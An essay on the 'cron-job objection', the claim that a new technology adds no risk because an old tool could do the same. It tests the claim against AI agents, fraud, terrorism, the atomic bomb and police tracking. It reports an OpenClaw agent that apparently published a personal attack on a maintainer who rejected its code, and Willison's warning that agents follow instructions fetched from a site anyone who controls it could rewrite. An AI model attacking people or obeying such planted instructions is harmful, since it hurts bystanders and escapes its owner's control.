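# "I could do this with a cron job": the argument that a new technology adds no risk because a simple tool could do the same

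## What the objection says

The cron-job objection is the argument that a new technology adds no risk, because a simple tool that people already have could do the same thing. It takes its name from cron, a program that has run commands at set times on Unix-like computers since 1975. Programmers raise the objection mostly about software, but people also make it in debates about police surveillance, forged images, hacking and biological weapons, with another familiar tool in place of cron, and it is sometimes right.

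Two remarks about OpenClaw from early 2026 illustrate the objection. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to take actions and react to the results. Many owners had connected their agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read weblog, warned that every four hours a connected agent would fetch instructions from the internet and follow them without its owner asking. Anyone who ran Moltbook, or broke into it, could have rewritten those instructions. The site's front page listed 32,912 agents at the time.

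The objection to Willison's warning is that a cron job can do the same thing. Engineers were already describing OpenClaw in those terms. The review *Who is OpenClaw for?* describes the heartbeat, the timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals, as "a configurable cron job". The review was not a reply to Willison. Its criticism was that the product had no obvious user. But the same description becomes a rebuttal when it is used to answer the warning. The argument is then that computers have run tasks every few hours with nobody at the keyboard for fifty years, so there is no reason to be afraid when OpenClaw does it.

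### What a cron job does

Cron reads a table in a text file that lists one job per line. Each line has five fields for the time (minute, hour, day of the month, month, day of the week), followed by a command. A typical line schedules a command to empty the web server's error log at one minute past midnight every day. An early version of cron checked the table once a minute, ran any command whose time matched the clock, and went idle until the next minute.

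Cron does little more than repeat a fixed command. It does not check the result, so if the command fails, or somebody has moved the log to another folder, the same command runs again the next night. Some versions e-mail the command's output to the owner of the job, but that person still has to read it and act on it.

Cron can run any command, though, so "a cron job could do that" can refer to very different programs. Suppose a parent wants to know when a school announces after-school activities that begin in March or April. Cron can fetch the school's web page every morning, but somebody has to write a script that finds the dates in the page's code, and fix it when the school redesigns its site. Alternatively, the script could send the page to a language model and ask whether any activities begin in those months. The cron job would then do what the agent does, but only because its script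 includes most of an agent.

So the engineer is right about the timer. OpenClaw has since retired heartbeats as a separate feature, and according to its *Heartbeat migration* guide, the periodic check is now an ordinary scheduled job that runs every 30 minutes by default. The unusual part is the command that the timer runs. In the setup that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes, each heartbeat prompted the model to read a checklist and bring up anything that needed attention, so the model had to determine what needed attention.

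An agent that runs on a schedule can do things far removed from what was scheduled. In early 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, also built on OpenClaw, was looking for bugs in scientific software and submitting fixes. Its anonymous operator had told it to set up "reminder/cron-style behaviors for almost everything". A maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected one of its submissions, and a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer put 75% on the agent having written and published the post without instruction, 20% on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% on a human having done it while posing as an AI. These are his own estimates, and he was the target. If the agent did act without instruction, reminders that any cron user would recognise led to a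 personal attack that nobody had scheduled. If the operator was behind the post, a better comparison than cron is a person who writes such an attack out of a grudge.

### One argument, many tools

The objection is that a simple existing tool could do what this system does, so the system adds no risk. The cron job stands for whatever tool the speaker has in mind. When people worry that a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen, someone making the objection replies that "it is already on Google". The reply to worries about image generators is "Photoshop could do that", and the reply to objections about electronic tracking is that police could always follow a car.

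Nobody has traced "I could do this with a cron job" to a first speaker, and there probably wasn't one. The phrase is a convenient name for a form of argument that people keep coming up with independently.

Someone who brings up cron can grant that the agents are acting, and that their actions have effects, and still hold that none of it is new. A similar-sounding reply denies that anything real is going on. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing about the agents' social network in *Moltbook*, was already tired of an argument in which one side says "OMG this is so scary" and the other says it is "just like making a tape recorder repeat the words I AM ALIVE". Evidence that the agents really do things answers the tape-recorder reply but not the cron objection.

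Another writer on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz, responded in *welcome to moltbook* to a view closer to the cron-job objection, that researchers had already observed all the behaviour on Moltbook and so it was of no interest. He thought this was partly true, for the small group who had been watching, but that the network's scale and chaos still made it a valuable experiment. He was arguing that Moltbook deserved attention, which is a weaker claim than that it was dangerous.

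### The Dropbox comment

The best-known similar argument is also about usefulness. In April 2007, while applying for funding from the start-up investor Y Combinator, Drew Houston presented his file-synchronisation service, Dropbox, on Y Combinator's discussion site, Hacker News. A 22-year-old undergraduate with the user name BrandonM replied with three qualms, which the web page *Dropbox Feedback* reproduces in full.

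His first qualm was that a Linux user could already build such a system "quite trivially". The user would get an account on an FTP server (FTP is an old method of moving files between computers), use the program curlftpfs to make the account look like a folder on their own machine, and keep track of file versions in that folder with SVN or CVS. People on Windows or a Mac could reach the same account with software they already had. His second qualm was that Dropbox would not replace the USB drive, because people would still carry one in case they had no connection. Third, he doubted that it would spread by word of mouth, or make money without charging its users.

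Houston replied, and BrandonM conceded a good deal. He agreed that Dropbox was very good, easily installed software for Windows users. He also liked its efficient background syncing, since he had noticed some lag in curlftpfs himself. He still thought it was a bad idea to claim that Dropbox replaced USB drives. He hoped he had given Houston a preview of the criticism to come, and wished him luck.

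The exchange ended there, and nobody seems to have thought about it for years. After Dropbox grew into a large company, the first qualm became the standard example of an engineer who cannot see why anyone would want the finished product. People on the site now reuse its wording to joke about other products.

The site's moderator, who posts as dang, thinks it is probably the most cited comment on Hacker News, and has spent years defending it. He points out that "app" meant the application to Y Combinator, which the student was trying to help with. Most people in software then assumed that file synchronisation would never make a business, and Joel Spolsky, a well-known writer on software, was still mocking the idea in 2008. According to dang, Y Combinator was betting on Houston and had no particular faith in the product. In a later defence he adds that the earliest reference to the comment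 he can find on the site dates from August 2013, six years after it was posted, when everybody knew the product had succeeded, and he calls the mockery hindsight.

One user in that later thread disagreed, replying that the comment reads as criticism of the product, whatever "app" meant, and that most customers will never assemble four tools themselves because they lack the knowledge and don't want the bother. This reply bears on whether the student's first qualm was sound, whereas dang's history bears on whether he deserved the ridicule. The student himself agreed in 2018 that the first qualm wasn't sound, calling it "short-sighted" and attributing it to tunnel vision, but he stood by the other two.

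A Linux user of his skill probably could have built something like Dropbox in an afternoon. The mistake in the first qualm was to conclude that other people had no use for Dropbox. What is easy for an expert may be out of reach for most people, and plenty of experts would rather not spend the afternoon.

The story does not support much more than that. People remember this comment because the product succeeded. Programmers have presumably said the same of many products that then failed, and no one quotes those remarks, so we cannot infer from this story how often "you could build it yourself" is a mistake. The product also needed millions of ordinary customers, while a danger may need only a few capable people. If those few can already manage with the old tools, making the job easier for everybody else might change little.

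A new technology can also add risk without being more useful. In *Why Do I Need Agents When I Have Requests, CRON Jobs, and Events?*, Kin Lane (2026) wrote that web requests, cron jobs and triggers that respond to events cover any automation he encounters, and that he could not see why he would need an agent. This is the same objection as the Dropbox comment. But Lane also thought agents posed a risk that his cron jobs did not. He and his wife concluded that the craze was partly "a data heist", in which users install a program and hand over their files, applications and secrets, even though it may do none of what its makers promised.

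### Four terms for measuring added risk

The added risk of a new system is measured against a *baseline*, the situation without that system. For an image generator, the baseline is a world that already has Photoshop.

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. If a town has twenty shops that sell kitchen knives and a twenty-first opens, somebody may well commit a crime with one of its knives, but the shop adds almost nothing to the danger of living there.

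*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a tool than without it. It varies from person to person. Dropbox provided little uplift to a student who already knew how to use curlftpfs, but a lot to an office worker on Windows.

*Expected harm* puts numbers on the damage. It is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage of each success:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

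Suppose a swindler sends 1,000 e-mails, one in 500 recipients falls for the scam, and each victim loses $1,000. The expected harm is $2,000. If a new writing tool doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to $4,000. The additional $2,000 is the tool's marginal risk, measured against a baseline in which the swindler writes his own e-mails. Someone who objects that the swindler could have done this with a cron job is claiming that the marginal risk is zero.

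## The argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the cron-job objection goes like this:

1. A simple tool can do what the new system does.
2. The tool is already available.
3. A system adds risk only if it makes possible something that was not possible before.
4. So the new system adds no risk.

If the three premises are true and "can do" means the same thing throughout, the conclusion follows. In conversation, people usually state only the first premise, sometimes adding the second ("it is already on Google"). They almost never state the third, although the conclusion depends on it, and it is the easiest to refute.

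### What "can do" means

People who say "a cron job can do that" rarely specify what they mean by "can." A cron job may be able to do the task once but not a million times. An expert may be able to set it up when most people couldn't, as with Dropbox. Or it may be possible in principle, but nobody would pay for it.

Fraud by e-mail is an example. Phishing is the use of e-mails to trick people into giving away passwords or money, and most of it is crude. In spear phishing, the swindler studies one victim and then poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a boss or a bank. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, points out that people could always do this, but it took hours or days per victim, so it was worth doing only when the victim had a lot to lose. He adds that most people aren't ruthless enough to cheat the elderly out of their savings. He expects language models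 to remove both limits. Long before language models, a swindler could write your grandmother a convincing, carefully researched e-mail, but almost no grandmothers received one.

One way to test a claim like this is to specify who can do it, how many times, and how much money or effort it takes. Willison warned about the instructions that agents fetched from Moltbook. A programmer can get much the same behaviour from one line of cron that downloads a file and runs whatever is in it. In that sense the objection is correct, and the line would endanger the programmer's own computer. But Willison was worried that a single site could instruct tens of thousands of agents at once. For cron to match that, tens of thousands of people would have to add the same line, pointing to the same site. They could have done so at any time, but there is no sign that they did. Automatic software updates would be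 a better comparison for someone who wanted to play down the warning, because they already fetch and run code on far more machines than that.

### The Turing tar-pit

If "can do" only means "can do in principle", it is true of nearly every programming tool. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. Given enough time and tape, this simple machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. Almost every programming language can do the same. In *Epigrams on Programming* (1982), the computer scientist Alan Perlis warned about the "Turing tar-pit", his name for a language that can express any program but makes every worthwhile one hard to write.

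*Tradeoff between expressiveness and performance*, a slide for a University of Washington computer science course, still uses the line to introduce the point that students could in principle write any program they care about in any language, but that the course is about how effectively they can do it.

The appeal to possibility in principle proves too much. A language model's answer is the result of a very long series of multiplications and additions, which a clerk with a pencil could work out if he had enough paper and lived long enough. If possibility in principle were enough to show that a system adds no risk, then no computer program, not even a virus, would ever have added any risk, and by the same reasoning no program would ever have been useful.

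This mistake is easy to make with cron, because whenever somebody names a task that cron alone cannot do, the speaker can add another script. "A cron job could do that" stays true, but each added script makes the job less like the simple tool that made the claim reassuring.

### One script for every task

People make a mistake about software when they go from "for each of these tasks there is a script" to "there is a script that does all of these tasks". It is the same mistake as concluding that one key opens every lock because every lock has a key.

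Suppose an office assistant gets fifty different small jobs in a week, such as renaming scanned invoices, finding out which supplier has changed its address, and moving a meeting that clashes with a public holiday in Portugal. An engineer who saw the list on Friday could probably write a short script for nearly every job. But that would mean writing almost fifty scripts, and the engineer couldn't start until he knew what the jobs were. Because the scripts can't interpret new requests, somebody would also have to read each one and decide which script to run.

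In hindsight, it is easy to overlook how much a script's author must plan in advance. After the attack on the matplotlib maintainer appeared on MJ Rathbun's blog, any programmer could have written a script to publish such a post. But the script would have needed the maintainer's name, the history of the rejected submission and the text of the attack, so its author would have had to plan the whole attack, whereas perhaps nobody planned the real one.

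None of this matters when the task is known and never changes. A company that wants to copy its database every night needs one script, and an engineer would be right to say that an AI agent adds nothing to the job.

People also infer that a system is simple because its parts are simple. OpenClaw has a timer, some text files and a loop, and an engineer could write any of these in a few hours. Its language model is not simple, but the inference would be unsound even if every part were. A computer's processor consists of switches, each simpler than a cron job, yet it can do far more than a single switch can.

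A system can be harder to understand than its parts, so it isn't enough to look at the parts separately. A hundred cron jobs that never use each other's output are together as simple as the individual jobs. But if the output of one job determines what the next one does, someone who understands every job may still not know what the chain will do, especially when one job fails.

### Available to whom

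A tool matters as an alternative only if the person who would do the harm knows it exists, can use it, and is willing to take the trouble. Photoshop has been on sale since 1990, but most people who own it could not produce a forgery that would fool a newspaper. Those who say a tool is available mostly find it easy to use themselves, and experiments suggest that they are poor judges of how hard others would find it.

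Psychologists and economists call this problem the curse of knowledge. People who know something find it hard to estimate the judgements of people who don't. The term comes from Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict the 1980 figures. Other students received the same reports with the true 1980 figures filled in, and earned money by estimating the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the true figures, since the first group had not seen them, but they couldn't, and their estimates fell between the first group's average and the truth.

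Camerer and colleagues measured the error with a weight, *w*:

estimate of the others' prediction = *w* × the true figure + (1 − *w*) × the others' actual prediction

There is no curse when *w* is 0, and when *w* is 1 the informed person behaves as if everybody knew what he knows. In an invented example, if the first group predicts $3 and the true figure is $4, an informed person with a *w* of 0.5 will think the first group predicted $3.50.

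Feedback after each guess on what the first group had predicted made no apparent difference, though only 13 people received it. When informed students traded with one another in a market, the error fell by about half.

Predicting earnings is quite different from judging whether other people could manage a task. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports a closer test. Fourteen people had up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle that required an insight. Only six succeeded, and the average time, including those who never finished, was 422 seconds. Other participants saw the puzzle and predicted how long a solver would take. Those who did not know the solution predicted 281 seconds on average, and those who had been given it predicted 216. Predictors who guessed too high earned nothing, which makes the absolute numbers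 harder to interpret. But this rule applied to both groups, so the difference between them is informative.

In another of their experiments, 66 students watched clips that alternated between two almost identical pictures. In one clip, the shadow of a helicopter disappeared. Of the students who had to find the difference themselves, 20% succeeded. When students did not know the difference in advance, they guessed on average that 30% of their classmates would spot it, compared with 58% when the instructions revealed it.

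The 13 students who found the difference without help are the most like our engineer. They knew from experience that they had to search for it, yet they guessed that 63% of their classmates would find it. The students who had failed to find it guessed 22%, which was nearly right.

This matters in practice because journalists and officials who want to know whether "anyone could do this already" will naturally ask an expert. Loewenstein and colleagues let 53 people choose whether to tie their pay to a predictor who knew the puzzle's solution or to one who didn't, and 33 chose the predictor who knew, a majority small enough that it could be chance. They also cite a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, in which experts at using a telephone headset were worse than moderately experienced users at predicting how long beginners would need to learn it.

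It isn't clear how widely the effect applies. Loewenstein and colleagues warn against generalising from puzzles whose solutions seem obvious afterwards. They note that learning a surprising answer to a trivia question often helps people predict that few others will know it. But Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, found that learning the answers can make predictions worse for trivia too. They had 131 students answer 40 questions, see the correct answers, and estimate how many other students would know each one, then repeat the exercise twice. By the third round, the students' estimates were further off on average, and they were worse at telling the hard questions from the easy ones.

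Tullis and Feder's explanation is that learning removes useful evidence. A person who struggles with a question has a clue that others will struggle too, and he loses that clue once he knows all the answers. If this is right, telling an engineer to allow for his expertise may not help much, because he no longer remembers which steps were confusing. They also cite earlier work in which warning people about the bias failed to reduce it. Watching some beginners try the task would be more useful.

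These were all small tasks, mostly done by students, and none of them was dangerous. They give us reason to expect that experts are overestimating when they say "anyone could do this", but we can't tell from them by how much.

### Whether the expert could do it

People also overestimate their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

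The ratings fell after people tried to explain. The drop was about half a standard deviation, according to a later estimate from the 2002 data. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues replicated the result in three preregistered experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023). In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the five they had not. To test whether people simply give lower ratings the second time they are asked, the later experiments included a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Trying to explain still made people less confident, even about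 unrelated things. For example, people who had explained a zipper said they knew less about how snow forms.

Someone who says "I could do this with a cron job" is partly claiming to understand a mechanism, since he believes he could explain how the replacement would work. He may overestimate his understanding even if he has technical training. Fisher and Keil found in *The Curse of Expertise* that graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from the subject they had studied at university.

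The claim that "it is already on Google" has a similar problem. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may believe they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI. Someone who has never tried to follow the instructions on a web page may mistake their existence for the ability to carry them out.

So a good response to the objection is to ask the speaker to write the script down. For the school's after-school activities, he would have to say which page the script reads, how it recognises a date, and what it does when the school puts the list in a PDF. If he can answer all of this, the objection is stronger. Many engineers have set up cron hundreds of times, and people judge their knowledge of procedures fairly well, so I expect the illusion to be weak for cron itself and much stronger for everything it has to run.

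Asking for the steps is just as useful with the person giving the warning. Someone who is sure that an AI agent could bring down a power station may find, when he tries to write down how, that he can't fill in the steps between the beginning and the end.

### Possible before, but less often

The objection also assumes that a system adds risk only if it makes something possible for the first time. The swindler whose writing tool doubled his success rate is a counterexample. He could already send his e-mails without the tool, but using it cost his victims another $2,000.

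The number of attempts can matter much more than the success rate. In an invented example, every successful fraud does the same damage, so we can measure the harm by counting successes. The number of successes in a year is the number of people attempting the fraud, times the attempts each person makes that year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| | People | Attempts each | Chance of success | Frauds per year |
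|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the simple tool | 100 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| With the new system | 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 2,000 |

The new system leads to 1,980 more victims than the simple tool, even though it makes no new kind of fraud possible. With either one, 2% of attempts succeed and each victim loses the same amount. But the new system has ten times as many swindlers, because it can be used by people who found the old tool too difficult or too much trouble. Each swindler also makes ten times as many attempts, because an attempt takes less time.

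Potential victims might become more suspicious, or e-mail providers might improve their filters. But to keep the total at 20, these defences would have to reduce the chance of success from 2% to 0.02%.

Someone could try to rescue the premise by saying that 2,000 frauds a year were not possible before, so the system did make something new possible. But then the simple tool cannot do what the new system does, and the objection fails at its first premise instead. To keep both premises, the speaker has to use "possible" to mean "possible at that scale" in one and "possible at all" in the other. (Whether more of an old harm counts as a new kind of risk is a separate question.)

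Now suppose there is a bottleneck, because the stolen money has to pass through somebody's bank account and the swindlers can find only enough willing account holders for 25 frauds a year. The number of frauds then equals the number of successful deceptions, up to a maximum of 25. The simple tool still leads to 20 frauds, while the new system leads to 25, because the swindlers can collect the money from only 25 of its 2,000 successful deceptions.

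So the number of frauds rises from 20 to 25, and the cron-job objection is nearly right. It would be exactly right if there were only enough account holders for 20 frauds or fewer, because the new system would then add none. In that case, a warning that cited the hundredfold increase in attempts would be badly misleading about the harm, even though the figure was correct.

This depends on the bottleneck staying where it is. If the new system also helped swindlers recruit account holders, the limit would rise, and so would the number of frauds. We need to know what limits the harm today, and whether the system affects that limit, to decide whether the objection holds for a real system.

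### If it is so easy, why is nobody doing it?

The claim that a simple tool can already do the dangerous thing raises the question of why we don't see it happening all the time. There are three possible answers.

If a simple tool could already do the harm, we may not see it happening because few people want to do it. In that case, making it easier may change little, which supports the objection. Or the harm may be harder to do than the speaker claims. Then the simple tool isn't a real alternative, and a system that removes the difficulty could add a great deal of risk. The harm may also be happening already without our noticing. This would support the claim that the old tool works, but it would also mean that the danger is real, and we would still have to find out how much the new system adds to it.

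In May 2010, a few days after Faisal Shahzad's car bomb failed to go off in Times Square, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked this question about terrorism in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* He wrote that a terrorist needs only a gun or a bomb and a crowded place, all easy to find in the United States. Yet there had been few attacks since September 2001.

One reason he gave was that an attack is harder than it looks in films, because somebody has to bring together the people, the plan and the materials, and keep the conspiracy secret without making a mistake. Another was that there are far fewer terrorists than political speeches suggested. He also argued that small attacks did little for a group like al-Qaida, which needed something spectacular to impress its supporters after 9/11.

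Schneier's emphasis changed over time. In 2006, the *New York Times* asked experts for one major reason why there had been no second 9/11. His answer, published as *More Than 10 Ways to Avoid the Next 9/11*, began with the difficulty of carrying out a major attack. In *9/11 Made us Safer?*, written after the 2010 essay, he called the shortage of terrorists the primary reason and the difficulty of attacks the secondary one. The order matters because a tool that makes attacks easier is much more worrying if difficulty is the main obstacle than if there is hardly anyone to use the tool.

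He also thought the answer depended on who was attacking. He wrote that terrorism is easy for a loner who wants "to go out with a bang", but that an al-Qaida member trying to make a statement in the United States would probably make a mistake and get caught. "Terrorism is easy" is another claim that needs to specify who is attacking and what they want to achieve.

Some people argued that the government had secretly stopped many plots. Schneier rejected this in *Terrorism in the U.S. Since 9/11*, arguing that the Bush administration had publicised even the flimsiest cases, so it would have publicised these too. I find this convincing for terrorism, where the attackers want attention and the government wanted credit. It would be much less convincing for fraud or espionage, where the attackers hide and victims may never find out, or may be too embarrassed to say anything.

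The answers can also combine. In *What Happened to Cyber 9/11* (2018), a Schneier post republished by Security Boulevard, security researcher Rob Graham suggests that cyberterrorism doesn't happen because violent people and technical people have different motives, so the people who would want to do it are largely not the ones who could.

Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people want to carry out a deadly cyberattack and 10,000 have the skill. If the wish and the skill were unrelated, about ten people would have both. If Graham is right, fewer than ten do. A system that gave everybody the skill would raise that number to 1,000 without making anyone more violent.

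Schneier thought Graham had missed the most important reason, which was again that there aren't many terrorists. In the example, that would mean replacing the 1,000 people who want to attack with a much smaller number, such as five. Giving everyone in the million the skill would then produce at most five attackers. The small number of willing people therefore limits how bad things can get, but it doesn't show that we are already close to that limit.

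### Three other arguments

People often run the cron-job objection together with other reasons for not worrying, which need different evidence.

One of them is that the system is too weak to matter. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, its new language model. Carlini went as Google's representative to say that he thought OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. Six years later, between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, he wrote that he had been basically right, since GPT-2 caused no damage, but "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless only because it was not very capable, and the people at the dinner who worried about what later models might do had been right to worry.

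An argument from weakness goes out of date when the system improves, but the cron-job objection can still hold for a very capable system if the existing tool is just as good for the purpose. A speaker who isn't sure which argument he is making can ask whether he would change his mind if the next version were ten times better. If he would, he was relying mainly on the system's weakness, not on the comparison with cron.

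Another common reply is that someone else will build it anyway. People who make this reply accept that the system may be dangerous and deny only that one developer's restraint would make a difference. Their baseline is a world in which a competitor releases a similar system, whereas the baseline for the cron-job objection is a world with the old tool. Even if the competitor is certain to succeed, the date can matter. In the invented fraud example without the bottleneck, a six-month delay would prevent 990 frauds.

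The third is that the technology has only a simple mechanism. For example, people say that language models just predict the next word. This describes how a system works and doesn't compare its effects with those of any other tool. Even something as simple as a match can burn down a house.

The two kinds of understanding are easy to confuse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. He wants to know what to press, so an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help him. Likewise, explaining that AI agents consist of a loop and a timer does not answer a worry about what people will do with those agents.

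### The opposite mistake

It is just as wrong to assume that anything new or large must be dangerous. Even if the cron-job objection fails because no existing tool can do what the new system does, the system doesn't necessarily add risk, because most of what new technology makes possible doesn't hurt anybody.

A large number is also weak evidence of risk without some estimate of the damage. Computers run enormous numbers of cron jobs every day, and nearly all of them cause nothing worse than a full disk. Moltbook's size was a reason to look more closely at what its agents could do and who controlled their instructions, but the same number of agents would have been harmless if they had only told each other the time. In the fraud example with the bottleneck, attempts rose a hundredfold but the harm rose by only a quarter.

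GPT-2 is a real case of this mistake, at least if Carlini is right that OpenAI's worries about that model were completely unfounded. The predictions after 9/11 are another. In the post republished by Security Boulevard, Schneier recalls people saying that large-scale terrorism was the new normal and that attacks of that size would come regularly. The attack, which Schneier says "just barely succeeded", had shown that such attacks were possible. People then assumed they would be frequent, without asking how many others wanted to carry one out or how nearly this one had failed.

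## Whether a difference of degree can be a new risk

Few people would deny that the hypothetical swindlers did more harm with the new system, although they committed the same kind of fraud as before. In real cases, people have argued for decades about whether doing an old thing faster, more cheaply or more often creates a new danger, and whether a danger has to be new to matter.

### The atomic bomb and 220 bombers

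In 1944 the American government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to study what bombing from the air had achieved. The Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) estimated how many bombers carrying ordinary bombs could have done what the two atomic bombs did. Causing the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons of incendiary bombs, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of anti-personnel fragmentation bombs. Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons of bombs. The Survey assumed conditions like those on the days of the atomic attacks and the average bombing accuracy of the last three months of the war.

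Raids of this size had already happened. In March 1945, American planes dropped 1,667 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo in one night and burned down about fifteen square miles of the city. The Survey's summary report puts the dead and injured at about 185,000.

Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer who campaigned for air power, played down the atomic bomb by comparing it to a conventional air raid. He had toured Hiroshima and Nagasaki for the War Department. In *Atomic Bomb Hysteria*, which *Reader's Digest* printed in February 1946, he argued that about 200 B-29s with incendiaries could have done the same damage to Hiroshima, and that the bomb would have done much less damage to a city of steel and concrete such as New York.

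The Survey's estimate supports him on the first point. Air forces could already destroy a city before August 1945, as the bombing of Tokyo showed.

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, gave the best answer to this in *The Absolute Weapon*, a book he edited and partly wrote in the same year. He thought that one to ten atomic bombs could destroy any city in the world, and that needing so few made the existing defences nearly useless. His argument did not require the bomb to do anything to a city that fire could not do.

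Brodie's example was the defence of London against the V-1, a German flying bomb. On the best day, in August 1944, the defenders destroyed 97 of the 101 that approached, and four reached the city. He remarked that if those four had been atomic bombs, the surviving Londoners would not have considered the record good.

The same arithmetic applies to bombers. Suppose 220 ordinary B-29s set out for a city and the defenders shoot down nine in ten. The 22 that get through can do about a tenth of the damage done at Hiroshima, and few air forces could accept losing 198 planes and their crews for that. If each plane carries an atomic bomb and the defenders shoot down the same share, the attacker can still destroy up to 22 cities. Brodie also pointed out that an attacker could accept losing every plane if each one destroyed a city. The planes would then not need fuel for the return trip, so they could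 reach many more targets.

He concluded that the main purpose of armed forces would have to change from winning wars to preventing them, even though 220 planes could do the same work as the new weapon.

De Seversky was closer to the truth about early 1946 than he looks today. The United States had only a handful of atomic bombs, and this bottleneck meant that it could not have destroyed 22 cities with them. Brodie expected the bottleneck to disappear. He thought that there was plenty of raw material, and that other countries would be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years. (The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.)

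The bomb did have one new kind of effect, radiation sickness, which incendiaries don't cause. But Brodie's argument would work equally well for a bomb without radiation.

### Following a car

American courts have been ruling on a version of the cron-job objection since the 1980s, because police keep acquiring new ways to follow people. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches", and police usually need a warrant from a judge for anything that counts as a search. The government has often argued that using a new device isn't a search, and so needs no warrant, because an officer in a car could have learned the same thing.

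The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had hidden a small radio transmitter in a container of chloroform, which helped them follow a car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that a driver on public roads cannot expect his movements to be private, since anyone could have watched him. The defendant warned that such a ruling would let the police watch every citizen around the clock. The Court replied that if "dragnet-type" surveillance ever occurred, there would be time then to decide whether different principles applied.

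In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but for different reasons. Five relied on the police having physically tampered with the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three others, thought the tampering didn't matter. He wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have needed "a large team of agents, multiple vehicles, and perhaps aerial assistance", so the police rarely did it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, one of the five, agreed with Alito that tracking for that long invaded people's privacy.

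Alito was saying that people had been safe from this kind of surveillance because it cost too much, although no law had forbidden it. GPS ended that protection by removing the cost.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied this to mobile phones. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a week of phone company records showing which masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search. It later said in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that it had given weight to two features of the records besides their detail. They covered everybody with a phone, including people nobody suspected, and they let the police look up someone's past movements without having decided in advance to follow them.

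The second feature looks like a difference in kind, because an officer sent out today can't follow a man last Tuesday. But a large enough police force could have a record of last Tuesday if it followed everybody all the time and kept the notes. Judge Richard Posner imagined such a force in 2007, in a GPS case that the police won. He warned that it was too early to say that tracking every vehicle in the country could never be a search because it was merely "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers". Anyone who assumes ten million more officers can describe almost any surveillance as something the police could already do.

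### The price of an hour

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what surveillance used to cost, which Alito had not done. They assumed that federal agents wanted to track a vehicle at all times without the driver noticing, and that each agent cost $50 an hour. They left out the cost of equipment and the work of reading the results.

Following a driver secretly takes about five agents in five cars, because a single car will soon lose him or make him suspicious. A beeper reduces this to two agents in one car. With GPS, two agents spend an hour attaching the device and another hour removing it, and the only other cost is a service fee of $40 a month. A phone company can track him without any agents on the street.

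| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over a week | Per hour, over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| One car, two agents | $105.00 | $105.00 | $105.00 |
| Secretly on foot, five agents | $250.00 | $250.00 | $250.00 |
| Secretly by car, five cars | $275.00 | $275.00 | $275.00 |
| Beeper | $113.33 | $106.19 | $105.30 |
| Device imitating a phone mast | $105.00 | $105.00 | $105.00 |
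| GPS device | $10.00 | $1.43 | $0.36 |
| Phone company: AT&T | $5.21 | $1.64 | $1.19 |
| Phone company: T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone company: Sprint | $1.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 |

Tracking a suspect for 28 days would cost $184,800 with five cars and $240 with a GPS device, a 770-fold difference. The beeper in *Knotts* saved much less, since five cars cost only about 2.6 times as much as one car with a beeper.

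Bankston and Soltani propose, as a rule of thumb, that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Under this rule, using the beeper was not a search and using the GPS device was, which matches the outcomes of both cases.

The cost of older methods had also limited how many people could be tracked at once. After *Jones*, the FBI said it had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Secretly following 3,000 people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents at a time, more than the 13,785 the FBI had, and following them around the clock would take even more because agents would have to work in shifts.

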